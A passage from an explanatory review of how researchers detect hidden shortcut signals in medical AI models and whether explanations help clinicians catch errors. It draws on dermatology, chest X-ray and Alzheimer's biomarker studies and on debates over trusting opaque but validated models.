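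The team trained ten generators, one for each system on each of two image collections, and the dermatologists reviewed thousands of images. They noted darker pigment in the lesion more often than any other difference. Darker pigment almost always accompanied a malignant prediction, which matches how dermatologists judge moles. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic system trained only on ordinary photographs, which rated darker lesions as less suspicious in images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin.

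The systems differed much more in how the skin around the lesion affected their predictions. Brown spots there made some systems predict cancer and others predict a harmless mole. Hair was usually associated with a benign prediction in dermatoscope images, but could be associated with a malignant one in ordinary photographs. Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author of the study, suggests in Stanford HAI's article that a training set may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain the predictions for ordinary photographs, but a similar explanation for dermatoscope images would require hair to be more common around benign lesions in the training data.

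Making images pinker also changed the predictions of most systems. The team could alter this attribute without a generator, by using a formula to shift the colour of the 20,260 original dermatoscope images. The predictions moved in the directions that the counterfactual images had suggested. DeepDerm, for example, rated pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma, one of the apps, rated them as more malignant. A different phone camera setting could therefore change the result for the same mole.

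The counts measure how often the dermatologists noticed a difference, not how strongly it affects the prediction. They might rarely list a faint change that has a large effect. The method also depends on two people being able to see and name what changed, which seriously limits its use for finding hidden signals. DeGrave acknowledges that a system may respond to something for which dermatologists have no concept.

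StylEx, a method developed by Google, also uses the model to search for signals. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* reports that Lang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. They then trained a generator that picks out the attributes that affect a classifier most and shows each one changing in an image. Experts use these images to hypothesise why an attribute is associated with the condition. The method could help identify signals such as those that indicate a patient's sex in retinal photographs, because nobody has to guess the attribute in advance. But it isn't designed to establish causes, and a visible attribute can result from social differences between groups of patients as well as from biology.

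### Testing a chosen attribute

Other researchers choose the attribute themselves. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray from a text instruction, such as "right upper lobe mass". A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 altered images realistic. For the six findings the team kept, the requested change appeared in 89–99% of images.

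The team took X-rays without abnormal findings, made six versions of each with one finding added, and ran them through four existing models. Adding any one finding changed the scores for all the others, although adding a hernia should not change the pneumonia score of a model that responds specifically to pneumonia. ElixrB, a general-purpose chest X-ray model, was among the worst affected. Its scores for pneumonia and for oedema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when the team added a different finding. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models treat any sign of illness as evidence for every disease.

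In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (September 2026), Xing, Rasal and colleagues tested a shortcut whose strength they controlled. The shortcut was the X-ray view, front or back, which can predict disease because it depends on whether the patient can stand. They trained ten models to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which the view and the fluid were increasingly associated. They then used a generator to show each patient from the other view.

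Changing the view changed 11% of the predictions when the training data contained no association, and 47% when the association was strongest. The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 across all ten models, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. Adding view-changed images to the training data kept the rate at about 11.5% even under the strongest association.

### When the generator is biased

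A change in the prediction is informative only if the generator changed what the researcher intended and nothing else. Generators learn from medical images too, so they can pick up the same associations as the model under test. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that most such methods "explain one black-box model using another".

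When Cooke and colleagues used RoentMod to add oedema to images, an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of them, which is medically plausible because heart failure often causes both. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35–50% of images when they requested any other finding. If a model's score for an enlarged heart then rises, the model may be right. Oedema also appeared in many images without being requested, so the large rises in oedema scores are hard to interpret. The rises in hernia scores are better evidence of a fault, because the readers rarely saw hernias that had not been requested. Cooke and colleagues also warn that the images may contain changes too subtle for people to see.

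Retraining gives some independent support for their conclusion. When the team added altered images to the training data, the new model did better than a comparable one on five of six findings at outside hospitals. We would expect this if the original shortcuts were real, although the extra training images might have helped for other reasons. However, the new model tended to miss a finding when another was present, because every altered image had only one finding added.

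Xing and colleagues measured their generator's mistakes more closely. When they changed the view, a separate classifier confirmed the new view in 99.6% of images but found the original fluid status in only 73%. Some of the other 27% will be classifier errors, and in others the generator probably added or removed fluid by accident. The 11% of predictions that changed in the model with no planted shortcut may therefore be mostly noise from the generator. A hospital that tested one model and found that 20% of its predictions changed would need that baseline to know whether 20% was high, and getting the baseline requires training a model on balanced data.

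Kelly and colleagues alter images without a generator. Given an image that the model classifies as healthy, their program finds the most similar image that the model classifies as diseased. It has already masked parts of this second image to find which pixels are enough to produce the "diseased" label. It then gradually shifts a small patch of the healthy image towards those pixel values until the label changes. The team tested this on 560 brain MRI images and 277 skin images, and reports that the altered images stayed closer to the originals than those made by generators.

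The altered patch may not resemble anything seen in a patient. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to expose a model that a trivial change can fool. But a model can respond strangely to any input unlike its training data, such as the impossible patients that SHAP creates. A changed label can therefore reveal a weakness in the model without showing what it uses on ordinary scans.

A team can answer most of this objection while keeping the generator. It can run images through the generator without requesting a change and measure how much the predictions change anyway. It can also have radiologists look for unrequested findings, as Cooke and colleagues did, and confirm at least one result with a simple formula, like the colour shift in the dermatology audit, or with real images, like Schirris and colleagues' sliding patches of real tissue.

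### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who have a copy of the model can also look at its internal values. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a chosen fact from those values. If h is the list of numbers that a network computes for one X-ray, a typical probe for sex is

P(female) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts any number to a probability. The researcher keeps the network fixed and fits only the weights w and the constant b, using patients whose sex is known. If the probe then works on new patients, the network encodes sex.

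*SHORTKIT-ML* describes a toolkit that combines probes with other detectors. On 1,491 chest X-rays from Boston, sex could be predicted almost perfectly from the 768 internal values of RAD-DINO, a general network for X-rays. Single detectors were unreliable. In simulated data with no shortcut, three of the 12 methods still reported one. Requiring seven of the 12 to agree removed these false alarms but would miss weak shortcuts, because only five methods detected a small planted effect.

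A probe can show that a network encodes a fact, but not that the network uses it. Drenkow and colleagues point out that a successful probe does not prove the dataset is biased either, because some information about an attribute may be relevant to the task even in a balanced dataset.

Probes also find only what the researcher looks for. A sparse autoencoder starts without a list. Single internal values usually mean little because a network spreads each pattern over many of them. Suppose a network has two internal values, and long DNA fragments add (2, 1) to them while chemical marks on the DNA add (1, −1). A long fragment with marks gives (3, 0). Neither number on its own stands for length or marks, but the two directions do. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such directions from many examples by approximating each list of internal values as

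h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. There are often thousands of directions, but training keeps all but a few of the f's at zero for any one input. The directions are called features. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to work out what those inputs have in common.

Researchers can estimate how much each feature f contributes to a prediction y from the slope ∂y/∂f, much as Grad-CAM does for its grids. This goes further than a probe because it addresses whether the model uses the feature. The slope gives only an estimate, and switching the feature off and rerunning the model would test this more directly. The autoencoder only approximates the model, so its features may leave out part of what the model relies on.

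### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

One medical use of these tools is a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. In January 2026, Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models, and Prima Mente, which builds models of human biology, published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a report on what one of Prima Mente's models had learned. Everything below comes from the companies' own report.

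Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. These fragments carry methylation, a pattern of chemical marks that differs between kinds of cell and changes in some diseases. Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion units of DNA sequence and methylation. The company then trained a classifier on the model's internal values, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had Alzheimer's, and the people with and without the disease were well matched for age and sex. The classifier combines millions of DNA fragments per person into one prediction.

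Goodfire's researchers expected methylation to drive the predictions, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. Their probes predicted both methylation and fragment length accurately from Pleiades' last layer, so the probes couldn't show which of the two mattered. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

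This is biologically plausible. DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and when a cell dies, enzymes tend to cut the DNA between nucleosomes. A piece from one spool is typically about 167 DNA letters long, or 147 without the DNA that links it to the next. Goodfire also reports that Pleiades represents lengths along a U-shaped curve that bends differently near these values. But one passage of the report describes the curve as flattest near 167 and another describes it as bending most there, so this finding is hard to assess.

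The researchers then tested fragment length without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. They drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people, ran feature selection on each, and kept the 11 features selected at least 90 times. They put these into a logistic regression and tested it on 25 people from OPTIMA, a separate group that differed in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis. For comparison, they repeated the process with methylation and with estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

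| Features in the simple model | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cells of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The result for length is encouraging because its whole interval is above chance, but it is very imprecise. If about half of the 25 patients had Alzheimer's, moving one patient from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUROC by about 0.08. The intervals for length and methylation overlap a lot, so the report's claim that length generalises better could easily be wrong.

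The test on new people was essential because there were about 30 candidate features per person in the training group. Even if none of the 2,478 features were linked to Alzheimer's, about 25 would look significant at the 1% level by chance. Resampling offers only limited protection because every resample comes from the same 81 people, so a feature that separates them by chance will tend to do so repeatedly.

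A larger problem is that the simple model doesn't test the claim about Pleiades. It was built to predict the disease, and fragment length could do that even if Pleiades relied on something else. Two tests that each classify 80 of 100 people correctly might agree on all 100, or on as few as 60 if they misclassify different people. To show that the simple model captures what Pleiades does, the researchers would have to compare the two scores person by person. They could also shorten the fragments in the data, keep the methylation as similar as possible, and see whether Pleiades' predictions changed.

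The evidence that Pleiades uses fragment length therefore comes from the nine features. They are a reasonable basis for a hypothesis, so the explanation is at grade 2, a testable claim, on the scale for explanations. It doesn't yet show how many of Pleiades' predictions someone could anticipate from fragment length.

It is also unclear whether fragment length reflects Alzheimer's. Goodfire acknowledges that it might track a confounder or an artefact of how the samples were collected. For example, if the patients' blood had stood longer than the controls' before processing, blood cells would have broken down and released their own DNA, changing the mix of lengths. The researchers reduced the effect of differences between batches by ranking each measure within each person. The separate test group also helps, unless its samples had the same difference in handling between patients and controls.

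They also tested their final model on people with Parkinson's disease, another disease in which brain cells die, and it did no better than chance (AUROC 0.51, interval 0.41 to 0.62). This makes it less likely that the model detects brain-cell death in general, but it doesn't rule out a handling problem specific to the Alzheimer's samples.

Goodfire called the work an early proof of concept and reported that validation in larger groups was under way. Fragment length is a promising candidate, but it won't be an established marker until independent researchers find the same pattern in samples collected and processed the same way. The work still narrowed the search considerably, because the companies now have one property of blood to measure, and other laboratories can measure it without Pleiades.

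### What each method can rule out

Much of the practical value of these experiments lies in the suspicions they remove. How much a negative result removes depends on the method.

| Method | Negative result | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data audit | The attribute has almost no utility | That the attribute alone was a useful shortcut in this dataset | Shortcuts that nobody recorded, or that combine several attributes |
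| Altered input | The prediction stays the same after many sound edits | That the model relies much on the attribute in images like these | Reliance on attributes that the generator can't alter or nobody thought to alter |
| Probe | The probe does no better than chance | That the fact is present in a simple form in that layer | The fact is encoded in a more complex form or in another layer |
| Sparse autoencoder | No important feature matches the attribute | Very little by itself | The autoencoder missed it, or split it over many small features |

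The table also lists the methods roughly in order of the effort and access they require. An audit needs only the data. An outside group can test a commercial model on altered images if the seller lets the group submit them. Probes and autoencoders need the model's internal values, which sellers rarely provide.

None of these methods can rule out that a real and stable signal comes from medical care rather than the disease. If a network detects collapsed lungs from the chest tube, altering the image will show that it uses the tube, but a doctor has to recognise that the tube is inserted after the diagnosis. No doctor can tell by looking whether a signal like fragment length comes from care or disease, so researchers have to test new blood samples.

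## Do explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors?

Developers can rule out many hidden signals before a model reaches patients, but not all of them. A common proposal is to help clinicians catch the rest by showing them an explanation beside each prediction. Supporters expect doctors to notice when the model relies on the wrong thing and overrule it. The FDA has encouraged developers to make a model's logic transparent, partly so that clinicians can review it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a guide for radiologists, advises that a model focusing on the wrong part of an image "should raise an immediate red flag".

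The proposal depends on how people behave, so researchers have to test it on people. So far, they have found that explanations often raise clinicians' trust in a model but rarely help them catch its mistakes.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Trust is how far clinicians say they believe in a model or would rely on it. Agreement is how often their final decision matches the model's output. The other two outcomes are accuracy when the model is right and accuracy when the model is wrong. Only accuracy when the model is wrong measures whether clinicians catch errors, and many studies report a single accuracy figure that hides it:

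overall accuracy = p · (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − p) · (accuracy when the model is wrong)

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question and is right in 90% of cases. Doctors follow it in 80% of the cases where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong, so their overall accuracy is 77%. If an explanation only makes the model more persuasive, raising agreement by 6 percentage points in both kinds of case, overall accuracy rises to about 82%, but doctors catch only 44% of the model's errors instead of 50%. If researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong half the time, the same explanation would not change overall accuracy.

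Few researchers have separately measured clinicians' accuracy when the model is wrong. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six of the 51 directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

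In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a 2025 study on predicting which patients need a hospital bed, ten clinicians agreed with the AI 86% of the time on average. The researchers interpret this as over-reliance, but the figure is hard to judge without knowing the model's accuracy, because clinicians should usually agree with a model that is usually right.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

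The best-known test of the proposal is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in *JAMA* in December 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read vignettes (written cases) about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

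According to The Hospitalist, participants saw nine vignettes. The first two came without AI predictions, to measure baseline accuracy. The next six came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see an explanation with each AI prediction and 231 to see the predictions alone.

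The trial's registry entry, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models, of which each participant saw one:

- One always predicted heart failure in patients with a body-mass index of 30 or more.
- One always predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.
- One always predicted COPD when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

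The explanations were heat maps. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one for the model biased by age. The map highlights bones outside the lungs because the researchers had trained the underlying network to predict age and then presented it as a pneumonia detector. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults to be obvious and expected participants to notice them.

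| Model | Heat map | Accuracy | Change from baseline in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.0% | |
| Standard | No | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard | Yes | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | No | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased | Yes | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, participants who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That range includes slight harm, no benefit and moderate benefit, so the trial doesn't prove that the heat maps were useless. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left participants about 4 points below their accuracy without AI.

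Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that participants diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. This makes sense because the biased models always erred by predicting a disease. Each biased model was unreliable about only one of the three diagnoses, so if the accuracy figures average over all three, participants did even worse on the affected one.

Some participants may not have known what to look for. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two-thirds were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. A warning might have helped. In Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment, a warning helped when people also saw concept activation.

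### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Some newer experiments use written explanations or cited sources, which language models can supply with each answer. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

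The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer in 93 of 121 cases if a source seemed to support CORA, but in only 17 of 50 if none did. This apparent support was harmful when the physician was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians then kept their right answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if none did.

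These figures don't prove that the sources changed anyone's mind. The physicians rated the sources themselves, and someone already inclined to accept an answer may rate its sources more generously. Also, no group saw CORA's answers without sources, so the sources' share of the overall gain is unknown.

Physicians had some reason to be swayed when a source seemed supportive, since CORA was right in 121 of the 144 such cases above. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right on about 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians who used it. However, the questions came from existing benchmarks, which the underlying language model may have seen in training. A version of CORA built on a model from the same family scored only 62% on open-ended questions from newer case reports. The two formats aren't directly comparable, but a physician's ability to resist wrong answers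 probably matters more on unfamiliar cases.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) isolates the effect of an explanation better, because it compares AI advice with and without one. It measures appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain must therefore have come from cases where the advice was right. Clinicians at work might respond differently.

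Experiments with heat maps have had similar results. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The improvement from adding heat maps was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decision changes they prompted were wrong. Although the predictions accounted for most of the gain, the review counts this study among the 23 of 34 that found a positive effect on decisions, so that total probably makes explanations look more useful than they are.

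In another experiment in the review, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. The extra detail didn't change their trust, but they were less accurate with it than with the simplest version. In a larger experiment, which covered 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heat maps didn't reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical scores.

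| What changed | Trust | Agreement | Accuracy when the model is right | Accuracy when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map added (Jabbour and colleagues) | | | 75.9% to 77.4% (standard model) | 61.7% to 63.9% (biased model), not significant |
| A source seemed to support the answer (Chanda and colleagues) | | Higher | Physicians' errors corrected: 34% to 77% | Physicians' right answers kept: 92% to 35% |
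| Written explanation added (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | | | Higher | Wrong advice overridden: 40.0% to 37.7%, not significant |
| Heat map added (92 radiologists) | | | | No improvement |
| More detail added (28 clinicians) | No change | | Lower over all cases | Lower over all cases |

None of these experiments found a clear improvement when the model was wrong. Results are more mixed across 13 studies in the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Explanations improved clinicians' performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. These counts cover performance in general, so in some of the five, explanations may only have made clinicians more willing to follow a good model. The review also notes that lower trust can be a good result, as in two studies where clinicians trusted the AI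 less after seeing explanations of its incorrect advice.

### Why clinicians accept wrong predictions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives an example from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

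| Experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of those mammograms right. In the study of hospital admissions, by contrast, clinicians with more years of practice agreed with the AI more often, although a sample of ten can't establish much.

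Clinicians may also treat an explanation as an endorsement of the prediction and be reassured by its presence, whatever its content. Ud Din and colleagues review an eye-tracking study consistent with this, in which physicians paid no more attention to heat maps when the AI's advice was unsafe. In another study they review, explanations raised six clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. Readers can also overestimate how much they understand, as 27 ophthalmologists did when researchers tested them on six kinds of AI output.

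Even a doctor who studies the explanation can't tell by looking whether it is faithful to the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that if two methods produce different maps, choosing the one that matches clinical intuition only confirms what the doctor already believed.

Lack of time makes checking harder. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 proposal for evaluating clinical AI, lists time pressure among the main causes of automation bias, along with highly accurate systems and prominent displays. People who have rarely seen a system fail have little reason to check it. Time pressure is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Jabbour's participants were responding to vignettes that kept no patients waiting, and they still accepted obviously biased predictions.

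Clinicians will probably catch even fewer errors than they did in the experiments above when a model relies on signals they cannot see. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. The clinicians in those experiments could at least attempt the diagnosis themselves, but a radiologist who uses REDMOD on a scan that looks normal has little basis for a second opinion. A heat map centred on the pancreas would look reasonable whether the model had detected an early tumour, the patient's age or fat in the gland.

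### When explanations have helped

Some studies report benefits from explanations, but they don't always test whether people catch errors. In the 2024 study *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations made participants more accurate, but the researchers showed them only correct advice, so an explanation that simply persuaded people to follow it would have produced the same result.

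The type of explanation and the reader's experience also seem to matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a chest X-ray study by Prinster and colleagues (2024), in which readers were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice when explanations pointed to features of the patient's own image than when explanations were based on typical examples. It also cites Gaube and colleagues (2023), who found that less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts gained no significant benefit. Receptiveness helps only when the advice is right, so neither finding shows whether readers caught more errors.

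Explanations that make clinicians compare possibilities look more promising. Both of the studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that found a safety benefit tested this kind of explanation. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and brought their trust closer to the system's reliability. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In both formats, clinicians have to decide which argument or case fits the patient, so they can't simply accept what they are shown. But both studies are small, and the accuracy gain in the second is modest.

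The review's strongest evidence for a related method, counterfactual images, comes from a randomised experiment with 118 non-experts. They preferred these images to heat maps and reported more trust and better understanding, but those outcomes don't measure whether anyone caught an error.

Explanations can also help when they contain a specific claim that the reader can check. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of software that assesses how far a cancer has spread, one type of explanation let readers verify individual lesions and spot local errors, but it didn't help them judge the reasoning behind the overall stage. The evidence came from interviews, so it shows how readers thought the explanations helped, not how many errors the readers caught.

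Unlike a lesion, a hidden signal is invisible until someone learns to see it, as ophthalmologists did with the sex signal in the retina. Similar training might let doctors check a model that relies on such a signal, but it can't protect patients from a signal that developers haven't identified.

### From vignettes to the clinic

Vignette studies can show that a particular explanation changes decisions under controlled conditions, but they are poor guides to how large the effect would be in practice. Participants in a web survey can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might reveal a model's mistake. They also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong.

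The share of wrong predictions is often artificial too. In Jabbour's trial, half of the AI predictions came from a biased model, and Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. Frequent errors might make participants more alert, while a clinician who uses a model for months may see so few errors that they stop checking for them. Long use could also teach clinicians where a model tends to fail. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to tell.

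Studies that use prepared images also miss errors that come from differences between the people doing the scans. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, describes a live experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound and used an AI system to help decide who needed a biopsy. The system's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The operators' recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw its output and 69.2% afterwards. Five patients are too few for a reliable estimate of accuracy.

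Doctors can also ignore a model in the clinic. A review by Ud Din and colleagues describes a prospective study in which 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while reading COVID-19 chest X-rays during normal work. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Another prospective study, at three centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis, so the setting and the design of the tool probably matter. The review found almost no evidence about whether explanations improve patients' health.

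Hospitals could directly measure how well clinicians catch a model's errors by recording the clinician's first decision, the model's output and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends. Once the true diagnosis is known, they could count how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one and how often they did the reverse. To learn what the explanation contributes, they would also need to show a comparable group of clinicians the model's output without the explanation.

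## Is an explanation needed if a model has been shown to work?

Clinicians rarely catch a model's errors by reading its explanations, and researchers have found even partial explanations for only a few hidden signals. Some doctors and philosophers conclude that hospitals should stop asking for explanations and demand better tests instead. Their main argument is that medicine already judges drugs by testing them, without requiring an explanation of how they work.

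Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Good evidence that patients improved was enough to justify using both drugs.

Convincing explanations have also led to treatments that harmed people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. Those who took the supplements got more lung cancer and died more often than those who didn't, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine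 in ten drugs that enter development never reach approval, although their developers usually had a biological reason to expect success.

A good trial is strong evidence that a treatment works even if nobody knows the mechanism, whereas a plausible mechanism alone is weak evidence. If the same is true of models, rejecting an accurate one because nobody can explain its predictions could lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people screened have a cancer. If an opaque model catches 90 of them and an interpretable one catches 85, with the same number of false alarms, a hospital that chooses the interpretable model misses five more cancers.

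The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues applied similar reasoning to post hoc explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argued that thorough validation protects patients better than explanations of single predictions. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), they accepted that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour. But a doctor looking at one patient's heat map can only use intuition to judge whether it makes sense. Ghassemi also worries that people trust explained models more even when those models are less accurate, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports.

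### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this position a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. They argue that a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the program is known to be reliable, staff have good reason to believe the next dose it gives is correct, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

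They also argue that explaining an opaque model only gives doctors another program to trust. Developers usually explain such a model with a second program that summarises the first. The second program may be just as hard to check. A third program could explain the second, but it would raise the same doubt.

This is a good argument against relying on heat maps, but it doesn't apply to models that people can read directly, such as a rule with three conditions, because they don't need a second program to explain them.

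Durán and Jongsma give four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable:

- Developers have compared its outputs with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Its results don't depend on some arbitrary choice in how the developers built it.
- Similar systems have a record of success, and people have learned from the failures.
- Experts in the field have examined the system and its results.

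It is hard to decide which cases to count. Suppose a model is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, or 95%. It is right for 882 of the 900 scanned on machine A (98%), but only 68 of the 100 scanned on machine B (68%). A doctor whose patient was scanned on machine B could truthfully say that the model is right 95% of the time, but would be trusting it far too much. As in the two-hospital example, splitting the results by machine would reveal the difference, but someone would first have to suspect that the machine mattered.

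Durán and Jongsma partly recognise this. They note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. They also suggest counting transparency as further evidence of reliability. In one passage they call transparency necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that trust doesn't require it.

They also don't think that a reliable result settles what a doctor should do. A model might correctly warn that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two doctors who both put safety first could still respond differently, with one giving antibiotics immediately and the other waiting for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling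 but still see reasons for fear. They begin with the same gap between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it.

### Is a model like a drug?

The comparison with drugs is weakest when a model's accuracy depends on the hospital where it is used. A drug's effect usually depends on biology that patients share, so aspirin blocks the same enzymes in Stockholm as in Taipei. A model's only information about a patient comes through scanners, record systems and staff habits, which differ between hospitals. If its accuracy depends on one of these, the model can fail at another hospital even when the patients are physically no different from those in the trial.

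Defenders of opaque models can reply that drug effects vary across populations too. Clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, works only after liver enzymes activate it, and many people have a less effective form of one key enzyme. That form is more common in East Asia than in Europe, so a trial in Europe could overstate the drug's benefit in East Asia. Trials also tend to leave out very old patients and those with several diseases, so doctors have to guess how well the results apply to them.

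The reply is right that no trial result applies everywhere. But drug effects vary mostly with patients' bodies, and doctors know many of the usual causes, such as genes, kidney function and other medicines. These causes also change slowly within a population. A model's accuracy can change overnight when a hospital replaces a scanner or updates its software, and staff may not think of this as a medical change. A drug's manufacturer also controls what is in the pill, whereas each hospital produces the images and records that go into a model.

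A laboratory blood test is probably a better comparison. Doctors use many blood tests without knowing how the chemistry works, but laboratories regularly check their machines against samples with known values. By this standard, a hospital could use an unexplained model, but it couldn't rely indefinitely on a trial done elsewhere.

Cinà and colleagues reject the drug analogy for a related reason. Hospitals allow only trained specialists to operate X-ray machines, because someone has to understand how complex equipment can fail. AI models can also fail in unusual ways, such as by relying on a spurious correlation or becoming unreliable when the input data change. And even if doctors tolerate ignorance about some drugs, that doesn't mean they should welcome more of it.

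Cinà and colleagues also doubt that clinical validation alone is enough. Trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients, and can be out of date by the time they finish. Hospitals can't run one for every proposed model. They therefore suggest using explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial, and to choose which patient characteristics to balance between the trial's groups.

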